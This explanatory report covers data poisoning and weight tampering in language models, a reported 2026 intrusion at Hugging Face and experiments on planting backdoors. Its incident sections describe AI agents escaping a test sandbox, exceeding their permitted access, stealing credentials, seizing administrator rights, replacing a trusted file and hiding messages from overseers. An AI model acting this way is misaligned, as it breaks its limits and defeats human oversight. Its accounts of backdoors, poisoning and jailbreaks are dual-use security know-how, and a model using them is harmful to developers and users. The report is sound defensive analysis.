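# Corruption of AI training data and model weights through cyber intrusions, and the changes in behaviour that follow

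## How a model is built and where an intruder could change it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights, and the most capable models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of example text. Someone who wants to corrupt a model can therefore alter the examples, so that the developer's own training corrupts the weights, or alter the weights directly. Altering the examples is called data poisoning.

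In information security, data, code or a model has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. Two related properties are confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read the information, and availability, which means that a system runs when people need it. A thief needs only read access to copy a model's weights, which breaks confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. Breaking integrity requires write access, the ability to change or replace a file or record.

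Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, consider integrity neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Companies protect availability because outages cost money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but they know of no equivalent for tampering. They also expect tampering to be harder to find in a model than in ordinary software. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but the effect of a poisoned training example is spread through the weights, and nobody can identify it just by reading them.

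Contamination is a broader term than poisoning, covering any unauthorised or corrupted material in training data or weights, whether or not anyone has seen an effect. It can happen without an intruder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepted as fair the criticism that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data.

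### Collection, filtering, labelling and storage

Most developers keep the details of their pipelines private, so the clearest example is an open one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights.

Building a model starts with collecting text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, puts the amount at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the code-sharing site GitHub, the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, pages fetched by the company's own crawler, private datasets from other firms, synthetic text from other models, and chats from users who permit it. An intruder with write access to the raw collection could add, delete or rewrite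 documents. The change would last as long as the developer kept using that collection, which may be longer than any one model is in use. The Olmo team took its pre-training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, so a planted document could be left out of one model's training data but included in the next model's.

Filtering software then removes duplicates, junk and unwanted material. An intruder who can change this software could replace a good filter with a poor one, or corrupt the data used to train the filter. Restoring the original filter does not remove the bad data that has already passed through. Read access can also help an intruder. In the scenario that opens their report, Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies who steal staff credentials, work out what a company's filters let through, and then flood public code repositories with text designed to pass them, all without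 editing a file inside the company.

Developers also pay people to produce training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers from outside platforms who pick the better of several answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. An intruder at such a supplier could reverse the workers' preferences before the developer received them. Mercor, one firm of this kind, has suffered a break-in. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a separate stage for a similar reason: a compromised annotator corrupts the training signal as it is created. A false label lasts as long as the dataset, and the developer's change logs will not show the tampering, because it happened before the file arrived.

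Stored data should have a provenance, a record of where it came from and every change since. It may also have a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. An intruder who can change the data but not these records risks being caught the next time someone checks one against the other. An intruder who can change both can make poisoned data look original. Batzolis and colleagues note this danger for provenance records. An altered dataset affects every training run that reads it until someone restores a clean copy, but it does not change models that already exist.

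### Pre-training, checkpoints and post-training

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large corpus. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, selected data. Many developers now put a middle phase between them. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this phase as typically longer than post-training, shorter than pre-training, and richer in specialised text such as code and mathematics.

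Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of pre-training, including the middle phase, and about 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The amounts of data differ far more than the training times. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the Olmo data as 23.7 terabytes for pre-training, 600 gigabytes for the middle phase and 180 gigabytes for post-training, so post-training used less than 1% as much data as pre-training.

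An intruder with write access to a running training job could change the training code or which data reaches the model. Repairing the code later does not undo what the model has already learned, because that is stored in the weights.

Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training. Long runs crash and restart from these copies (the Olmo timings include such restarts), so an intruder who replaced the latest checkpoint could corrupt everything that followed, although a replaced checkpoint has no effect unless it is loaded. Corruption can also spread when developers merge models. The Olmo team ran its middle phase twice in parallel and combined the results, and Batzolis and colleagues warn that averaging weights can carry a backdoor from one model into another.

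Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to weights below data poisoning because they consider such edits easy to spot. Many weights set to zero are visible, and random noise suddenly raises the model's prediction error, which developers log at each checkpoint. This reasoning is fair for crude damage, but it does not cover a careful edit that leaves the average error almost unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about a "model swap", in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one.

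Olmo's post-training has three steps, and an intruder with write access could corrupt each in a different way. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which an intruder could rewrite. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which an intruder could reverse. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for good answers, and an intruder could alter the code or the model that calculates the reward. The effect persists in every version built from the corrupted one, although later training may weaken it. If the base model is clean, the developer can go back to it and repeat post-training, which took nine days for Olmo, compared with 56 for the whole run.

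### Release and serving

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several parts of a released model that an attacker could alter without touching the main weights. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the main ones, can change the model's behaviour. So can the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The model's repository may also include code that runs when a user loads the model. Batzolis and colleagues point out that a model can look harmless at full numerical precision and behave differently once someone has compressed it by rounding its weights to save memory. Anyone who has downloaded a corrupted release keeps the corruption until they replace their copy. Automatic updates can deliver either a repair or a malicious version, often without anyone reviewing it.

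When a company serves a model itself, its machines load the weights from a stored file into memory. An intruder who changed the file would affect every machine that loaded it afterwards, until someone restored the correct file. A change made only in memory would be lost at the next reload. Without changing the weights, the intruder could also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) or switch off the safety filters around the model. A model's behaviour depends partly on these surroundings. Anthropic says its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards.

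Tampering is easier to detect once a model is being served, because its weights should stay the same and the company can compare their hash with a reference value. During training the weights change at every step, so Banerjee and Aarne concede that there is no stable value to compare.

### Poisoning from outside and tampering from inside

An attacker does not always have to break in. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish mainly between the two phases of training. The first, pre-training, relies heavily on public text, which anyone can publish. However, outsiders cannot be sure that their material will survive the filters, enter the chosen mix or have the intended effect. They may not need much of it, since one experiment planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite the real case of "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher who placed text in public GitHub repositories and, by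 their account, later used it to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an examination of DeepSeek's training data would be.

Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to corrupt it. Inside access is harder to get but more useful, because someone who has it can study the filters and write examples to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the open web. An outsider who steals an employee's password has the same access as that employee.

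The phases are not strictly separate, according to a footnote in the same report. Some post-training data is public, and some comes from users. Anthropic says that it may train on chats where a user has pressed a feedback button or agreed to share data, so a coordinated group could in principle reward bad answers without breaking into any system. Batzolis and colleagues describe this as a loop from the finished application back to the training data. The best-known example is a crude one from 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* describes how users fed it abuse until it produced offensive and racist statements.

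### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by purpose. One purpose is sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Ordinary performance tests should reveal much of this damage. They think states have little reason to sabotage models at present, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent.

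Subversion makes a model serve the attacker. Its simplest form is a consistent political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves as the attacker wants only when its input contains a feature called the trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for users whose files contain a certain phrase. Researchers measure such attacks by attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the corrupted model does what the attacker wanted.

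The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty. The literature disagrees about what already exists, mostly because definitions differ. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for a model that schemes for its master across many situations without needing a trigger, and they judge current models incapable of this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a broader definition, in which the model's outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. According to the paper, people can already train working examples of this kind into openly available models, and those examples evade tests that look only at outputs.

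### Drift, and why fixed weights stay fixed

A deployed model can start to perform badly without an attacker. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs *x*, written *P(x)*, for example when a support assistant built for English-speaking customers starts to receive questions in Portuguese. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers *y*, written *P(y|x)*, such as when a tax threshold changes and last year's correct answer becomes wrong. Model drift means any change over time in a deployed model's performance or behaviour, whatever its cause.

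In data drift and concept drift, the world changes while the model's weights stay the same. The model still responds to the same input in the same way, apart from the randomness that most systems add when they choose words. A tampered model's weights also stay fixed if the file is left alone, so its underlying behaviour changes only if someone or some process retrains it, updates it, replaces it or alters it in memory. Tay changed by the hour because it was designed to learn continuously.

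A model with a backdoor may work normally for months and then suddenly behave differently, even though nobody has changed its weights in that time, because the trigger has appeared in its inputs for the first time. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls this dormant poisoning and notes that an attacker could set it up well before a crisis. The date of the change in behaviour is therefore a poor guide to when the intrusion happened.

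### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among potential attackers. States have the money, the skills and a record of attacking nuclear and industrial systems, and are deterred mainly by the diplomatic damage they would suffer if exposed. Insiders come next, including people recruited by a foreign power, ideologues and people with a grievance. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as part of their job. Terrorist groups might also try, but their limited means would restrict them to crude poisoning of public data.

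Misaligned AI agents, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, are also on the list, because developers increasingly use AI to build its successors. The authors doubted that models of the time could manage such an attack. Anthropic nevertheless includes "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the risk pathways it assesses for its own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI traced to its own agents, has since reduced the doubt that models can carry out intrusions, though corrupting a successor's training would be a further step.

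Banerjee and Aarne rank criminals low among likely attackers because ransomware, data theft or the sale of stolen weights would pay better for less effort. They do consider a scheme in which someone buys certain shares and then biases a model towards them, but it would depend on traders following the model, good timing and regulators failing to notice. Hershkovitz counts cybercriminals and business competitors among the plausible attackers, since placing bad material where a system will ingest it can be cheap. The two views can be reconciled because Banerjee and Aarne cover only the most advanced models, while Hershkovitz includes public datasets, shared models and search-based tools, where a small attack may be enough. Criminals with little motive to alter a model may still gain the means to do so, since a gang that breaks in to steal data may come away with write access and could sell it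 to someone who wants to use it.

All such rankings are based on little evidence. Banerjee, writing separately, suspects that what is known about sabotage is skewed by survivorship bias, because victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise and successful attackers have no reason to.

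## Reported break-ins and tampering at AI developers and their suppliers

The best-documented intrusion at a company that other AI developers depend on was at Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers store models and datasets on its site and download one another's, so an intruder who replaced a popular file there without being noticed would reach many organisations at once. The intruders gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's internal systems. Nobody has reported that they altered a customer's model, and the evidence that they didn't is fairly good, although most of it comes from the two companies involved.

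### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. Its statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI later described the second model as a research prototype it had never intended to release.

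OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, able to issue commands and act on the results, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test machines were supposed to have no open route to the internet. They could fetch software packages only through Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and passes them on. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet starting on 8 July.

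Several agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials where other agents could access them. The agents could therefore change some users' files before they broke into the company itself.

An AI agent broke into Hugging Face by uploading a dataset that exploited flaws in how the company's servers process the datasets users publish. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the summary, the first flaw made a server return its own files, including passwords and keys, and the second let the agent run commands on the server.

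From there the agents collected more credentials and used them to move between clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. Most of what they needed was stored where a compromised machine could read it. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells identity-security products, reports 136 keys in a single stored object. One credential led to full administrative rights on several clusters because Hugging Face had given a shared internal service too many permissions. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server to administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

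The published accounts differ on how much access the agents gained. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a highly privileged program that agents created in another. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, reports administrative rights on two clusters within one second and access to most of the others with the same faulty setting. The difference affects the cost of the clean-up, but the agents had write access in both accounts, and OpenAI concludes that they could modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure.

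The agents seem to have done little with it beyond looking for answers. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The agents also read records of search queries. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Delinea says every destructive request the agent sent to cloud services used a test mode, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out.

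### What the agents could change at Hugging Face, and what they did change

Hugging Face's findings are strongest for the software it publishes. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that packages and container images (bundles holding a program and everything it needs to run) matched their expected hashes. A match is good evidence that the software was not altered, as long as the intruder could not also change the list of expected hashes.

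The agents used a stolen password to log in to one of Hugging Face's internal databases. Hugging Face reviewed the audit log for the whole period of the intrusion and, according to Delinea, found no writes from the compromised machines. Network records also showed no bulk extraction.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had "verified clean" its software images and packages, but only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It did not say how it had checked them. Schneier quotes a firmer statement from the timeline's summary, that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from the five datasets.

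Hugging Face presumably means that the agents left other people's files alone, which is the finding that matters most to anyone who had downloaded a model from the site that month. The agents did write to the public site. They published datasets of their own, used a public dataset to send commands to the servers they had compromised, and copied stolen material into public repositories.

Reports conflict on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's source code. noze says that they obtained write access to it through a compromised GitHub application, but that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code), branches (separate lines of changes) or workflow changes. A month later, OpenAI reported that on 13 July agents had modified a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. This triggered Hugging Face's automatic build system,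 which ran code that contacted an outside address. The proposal was then closed and the branch deleted, and the change never reached a release.

Both statements can be true if the review described what remained in the repositories, since the branch was gone by then. noze may also have shortened a more careful sentence. Delinea's wording, that write access to internal repositories "produced no change that shipped", fits OpenAI's account. Either way, agents used their write access to alter a private code repository at Hugging Face for a short time, and the build system ran their code.

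Hugging Face did much of the checking itself. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to the police, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI investigated separately and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour rather than Hugging Face's files.

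The two investigations partly corroborate each other because they began separately. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Still, when noze reviewed the timeline in July, it listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question. CrowdStrike's later involvement only partly resolves that question, because CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI.

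### The agents also tampered with OpenAI's systems

The clearest substitution of a trusted file in the affair happened at OpenAI. From 9 July, an agent exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the server store the agent's own container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the false one and run it automatically. The agent apparently did this only to get its code onto the machine it was supposed to attack in its test.

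OpenAI confirmed the substitution, which was a breach of integrity, but found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the false image. A human intruder might use the same method, because it didn't require access to the machine that would run the image.

The agents had even broader access to Artifactory a little earlier, between 26 June and 4 July, when they used administrator rights to install add-ons that ran commands on the server. Their activity became so heavy that the server failed. The environment it served handled model training as well as evaluation, so anyone controlling the server could in principle have put altered software into a training run. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked, but this does not settle whether it affected the training of its research models.

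OpenAI's chronology gives some reason to think that training was affected, although not through an altered dataset. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, asking for files they could not reach. The notes grew into a shared message board. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained while this board and unintended internet access were available. After OpenAI blocked the original methods in early July, agents using that model worked out a new way to pass messages by writing them into folder names.

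The timing is consistent with training having rewarded the model for breaking out, but the model's general training in persistence and in working with other agents could also explain the behaviour. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it, and moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage.

A key that one intruder steals and leaves behind can evidently give write access to others who took no part in the theft. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and they used it to make themselves administrators. In response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that the models had used for messages.

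One GPT-5.6 agent used leaked credentials to add a label to a repository of container images on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no sign of harm there beyond the misuse of one customer's account. According to Delinea, Anthropic separately disclosed that three Claude models had entered three organisations' production systems during misconfigured security tests.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM package

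Mercor recruits people to produce and judge training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Reports of its 2026 breach are about theft.

The break-in began with LiteLLM, a third-party open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Its maintainers said that on 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python packages. The added code collected passwords and keys from machines that installed it. This tampering is publicly documented, but its target was software that companies build around models, rather than the models or their training data.

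Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. That claim deserves less weight than the company's confirmation, since extortion groups have an incentive to exaggerate what they hold. But Mercor also had reasons to say little, so the claim could still be accurate.

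Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Both companies were responding to a loss of secrets, since training data for a leading model shows what its developer is trying to teach it, which would be useful to a competitor.

Stolen keys can carry write access, so tampering is possible, but the theft alone does not prove it. To check, investigators would need to find out which of Mercor's data stores the stolen keys could change, then compare the data customers received with copies made before the break-in. No published account of the breach describes such a comparison.

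### Exposures that included write access

Leaked access of this kind was a known problem well before 2026. In 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched code on Hugging Face and GitHub for access tokens, which are strings that work like passwords. DailyAI's *API tokens exposed on Huggingface and GitHub a huge risk* reports that they found 1,681 valid tokens. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these gave full control of an account.

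Lasso said the tokens gave it write access to the repositories of some well-known model families, including Meta's Llama 2. Anyone else who found them could have replaced the weights that other people were downloading. Lasso had set out to measure the exposure and warn the owners, and its count does not show whether someone else had found the tokens first. The 14 credentials that OpenAI's agent found in a public dataset three years later had been exposed by the same sort of mistake, and an intruder used them.

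In 2020, Microsoft researchers posted a link on GitHub to image-recognition models in cloud storage. In 2023, the security company Wiz discovered that the link mistakenly gave access to the entire storage account, about 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. Anyone with the link could also delete and overwrite files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models, which Microsoft was inviting people to download.

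Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. The company said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither firm reported an altered model. But the link had been public for nearly three years, and Microsoft's assurance covered customer data and other services, so it is unclear how thoroughly anyone compared the model files with the originals.

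In an earlier intrusion, in 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in its Spaces. These were keys that users' applications needed for other services, and some may have allowed changes. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company removed tokens shared across whole organisations so that it could trace actions to individual users. It also planned to replace its older read and write tokens with more limited ones. Shared tokens make tampering harder to investigate because the log does not show which user made a change.

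The ShadowRay attacks targeted Ray, an open-source system for spreading computing work, including model training, over many machines. Ray accepts jobs without a password because its developer, Anyscale, expects customers to run it inside a protected network, but many did not. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters since September 2023. In November 2025, it described a second campaign, in which the malware spread from one cluster to another.

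An intruder who can submit jobs to a training cluster can run any code there, which is often enough to change the data or the weights. Oligo warned of this, but it mostly saw attackers mining cryptocurrency and stealing credentials. Although they altered the machines, no victim has reported a corrupted model. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's expectation that criminals will prefer quicker ways of making money. However, a gang that wanted processors for mining would have had little reason to announce anything else it did.

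Criminals may be growing more interested in the models themselves. The security company Sysdig said in July 2026 that it had discovered ransomware aimed at trained AI models on company networks. According to Fortune (2026), these models are attractive targets because they are expensive to train and their owners may have no backup. Ransomware makes data unavailable, and its operators want the victim to notice. But a program that can find and overwrite a company's weights already has the access an attacker would need to alter them secretly.

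### Reported alterations

Only a few reports say that somebody actually interfered with a model's training, and they differ a good deal in quality.

The best-established case involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In a public statement in October 2024, ByteDance said that the intern had maliciously interfered with training tasks in a research project. It had dismissed him in August. According to the company, the interference did not affect its commercial projects, online services or large language models. ByteDance later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

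According to rumours on Chinese social media, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. The intern had supposedly hidden malicious code in files that the training system loaded. ByteDance called the figures seriously exaggerated, but it had an interest in playing down the damage, and people repeating the story had an interest in inflating it. The company's acknowledgement that someone with legitimate access disrupted its training work is reliable, because it embarrasses the company. Whether any model finished training with altered behaviour is unknown.

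The ByteDance case supports the concern about insiders, because an intern normally needs access to training jobs to do the work. By ByteDance's account, this was sabotage in the ordinary sense, and there is no suggestion that he tried to make a model serve someone else's interests.

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that groups of spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. He counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

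There is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place, because Google held both the reports and the accounts that sent them. How far they succeeded is less clear, as Bursztein did not publish a measure of how much spam got through as a result. The spammers did not need to break in. They used a button that Google had given to everyone, which in effect let each user add a label to the training data.

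The weakest of these reports comes from Pliny the Liberator, who claims that text he put on GitHub left a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 and that he used the backdoor to get past the model's safeguards. This required no intrusion either. Showing that the planted text caused the result would require evidence that DeepSeek had trained on it and, ideally, a comparison with a model trained on the same data without it. Outsiders cannot easily get either, because DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data.

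R1's generally weak safeguards are also a simpler explanation. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on the model, using an automated method for getting round refusals, and it complied with every one. If nearly any determined attempt succeeded, one more success is little evidence of what was in the training data. A chatbot that can search the web may also read the planted page while answering. Pliny's explanation may be right, but either of these alternatives could have produced much the same result.

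The following table sets the cases side by side. "None reported" means only that nobody has published evidence of a change.

| Case | What the intruder reached | Write access? | Was anything altered? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal clusters, credentials, private code, five customer datasets | Yes | A private code repository, briefly; no customer models reported | Hugging Face with outside specialists; OpenAI with CrowdStrike |
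| OpenAI's Artifactory server, 2026 | Software store for training and evaluation machines | Yes, as administrator | Yes: a trusted image replaced, with no known use of the false one | OpenAI with outside advisers |
| Mercor, 2026 | Company data; the full extent is disputed | Not established | LiteLLM itself, yes; Mercor's training data, none reported | Mercor; LiteLLM's maintainers for the package |
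| Hugging Face Spaces, 2024 | Secrets stored by users' applications | Possible through some keys | None reported | Hugging Face |
| Tokens found by Lasso, 2023 | Accounts on Hugging Face | Yes, for 655 users | None reported | Lasso checked the permissions |
| Microsoft storage link, 2023 | 38 terabytes, including public models | Yes | None reported | Wiz and Microsoft |
| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | Machines used for AI work | Yes | The machines, yes; models, none reported | Oligo Security |
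| ByteDance, 2024 | Training tasks in a research project | Yes, as an insider | Training disrupted; effect on any finished model unknown | ByteDance |
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | User reports that train the spam filter | Only through the public button | False labels submitted; effect not published | Google |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Public text on GitHub | Only to the researcher's own pages | Claimed, not established | The researcher and his co-authors |

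### What incident reports and breach surveys leave out

Reports cover only the tampering that someone noticed, and there is good reason to think that undetected attacks differ from detected ones. The agents in the 2026 affair carried out about 17,600 recorded actions against Hugging Face and related systems, and they crashed a server at OpenAI. Even so, both companies were slow to understand what was happening. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. noze reports that Hugging Face's security tools also produced warnings, which nobody connected while the attack was under way.

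An intruder who rewrote a few hundred training examples and left would be far harder to notice, and the evidence might be gone by the time anyone looked. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers who respond to such incidents, warns that poisoning may precede the first strange behaviour by weeks or months. By then the investigator sees a gradual change in the model's answers, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. If the model belongs to a supplier, the customer may have no contractual right to the supplier's help with the investigation.

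Even when logs survive, investigators can misread them and underestimate the damage. The agents at Hugging Face had disguised much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out how the agents encoded their messages.

Victims also decide what to publish and when. Delinea observes that Hugging Face was unusually open, but its account still changed. On 16 July it described two ways the malicious dataset had run code, but according to the timeline of 27 July, one of them had only read files. Delinea, drawing on the timeline, says the identity tokens the agents forged were only seen being used to read the agents' own private datasets. That is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's later report that an agent had used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from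 a user's account. Such corrections are to be expected from an honest investigation, but they suggest caution about companies that issue one short statement and never update it.

A company's reassurance after a break-in may rule out less than it seems to. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "No unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that nobody had write access. Similarly, the frequent statement that no customer data was exposed covers only confidentiality, so a company could truthfully make it even if an intruder had altered every dataset it owned.

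Surveys of data breaches do not fill the gap, because they usually count break-ins that the respondents know about, or the records and money lost in them. Of the cases above, such a survey would include Mercor, where the reports concern theft, but would probably miss ByteDance, where the culprit already had access. It would certainly miss the Gmail case, where spammers only pressed a button. Adding a question about poisoning would help only if the respondents had tested their data and models for it, because a company that has never looked will give the same answer as one that has looked carefully and found nothing.

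For the same reason, the number of known cases cannot be turned into a rate. The count misses hidden attacks, and weak claims such as the one about DeepSeek could inflate it. A rate would also require knowing how many developers have checked their training data and weights after an intrusion and how closely they looked, which nobody publishes.

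## Experiments on corrupted training data

No published account of a break-in compares a language model before and after an intruder altered its training data. Researchers have made that comparison by poisoning their own models, where they know exactly what they added and can train a clean copy alongside. They have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model with up to 13 billion weights. It is much less certain that so few could do something more damaging. The closest test so far used ten times as many documents and produced only a weak effect.

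### How a few examples can change a model

At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates how the weights would have to change for the model to predict each one better. It then averages those changes and applies a small part of the average. The update is new *w* = *w* − *ηg*, where *w* stands for the weights, *g* (the gradient) is the average direction in which the error grows, and *η* (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. One poisoned example in a batch of a thousand contributes a thousandth of *g*, and the other examples usually soon outweigh it.

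A rare trigger avoids much of this competition. Suppose an attacker adds documents in which gibberish always follows a made-up word that appears nowhere in the clean data. The model can learn this rule to reduce its error on the poisoned documents without increasing its error on clean data, because no clean example shows sensible text after the word. Further training may still gradually erase the rule by changing the same weights for other reasons.

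This also suggests why diluting the poison with clean text might not help. In a single pass through the data, the model trains on each poisoned document once. Doubling the clean text doubles the number of steps but removes none of those that include poison. This explanation is only an intuition, and some recent results do not fit it well.

Besides general sabotage and backdoors, poisoned data can give a model a false belief about one subject. A false belief needs no trigger, so it affects everyone who asks about that subject. Most experiments study backdoors, which are convenient to test because researchers can give a model the same prompt with and without the trigger.

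### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset and ran every combination three times.

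Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and produce nonsense afterwards. They tested this on 300 prompts by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

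The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but it did not require more poisoned documents. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

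The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset and 0.0035% of the 12 billion normally used to train the smallest model.

The proportion of poisoned data does not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0014% of the 12 billion training tokens, almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest model, but they had no effect.

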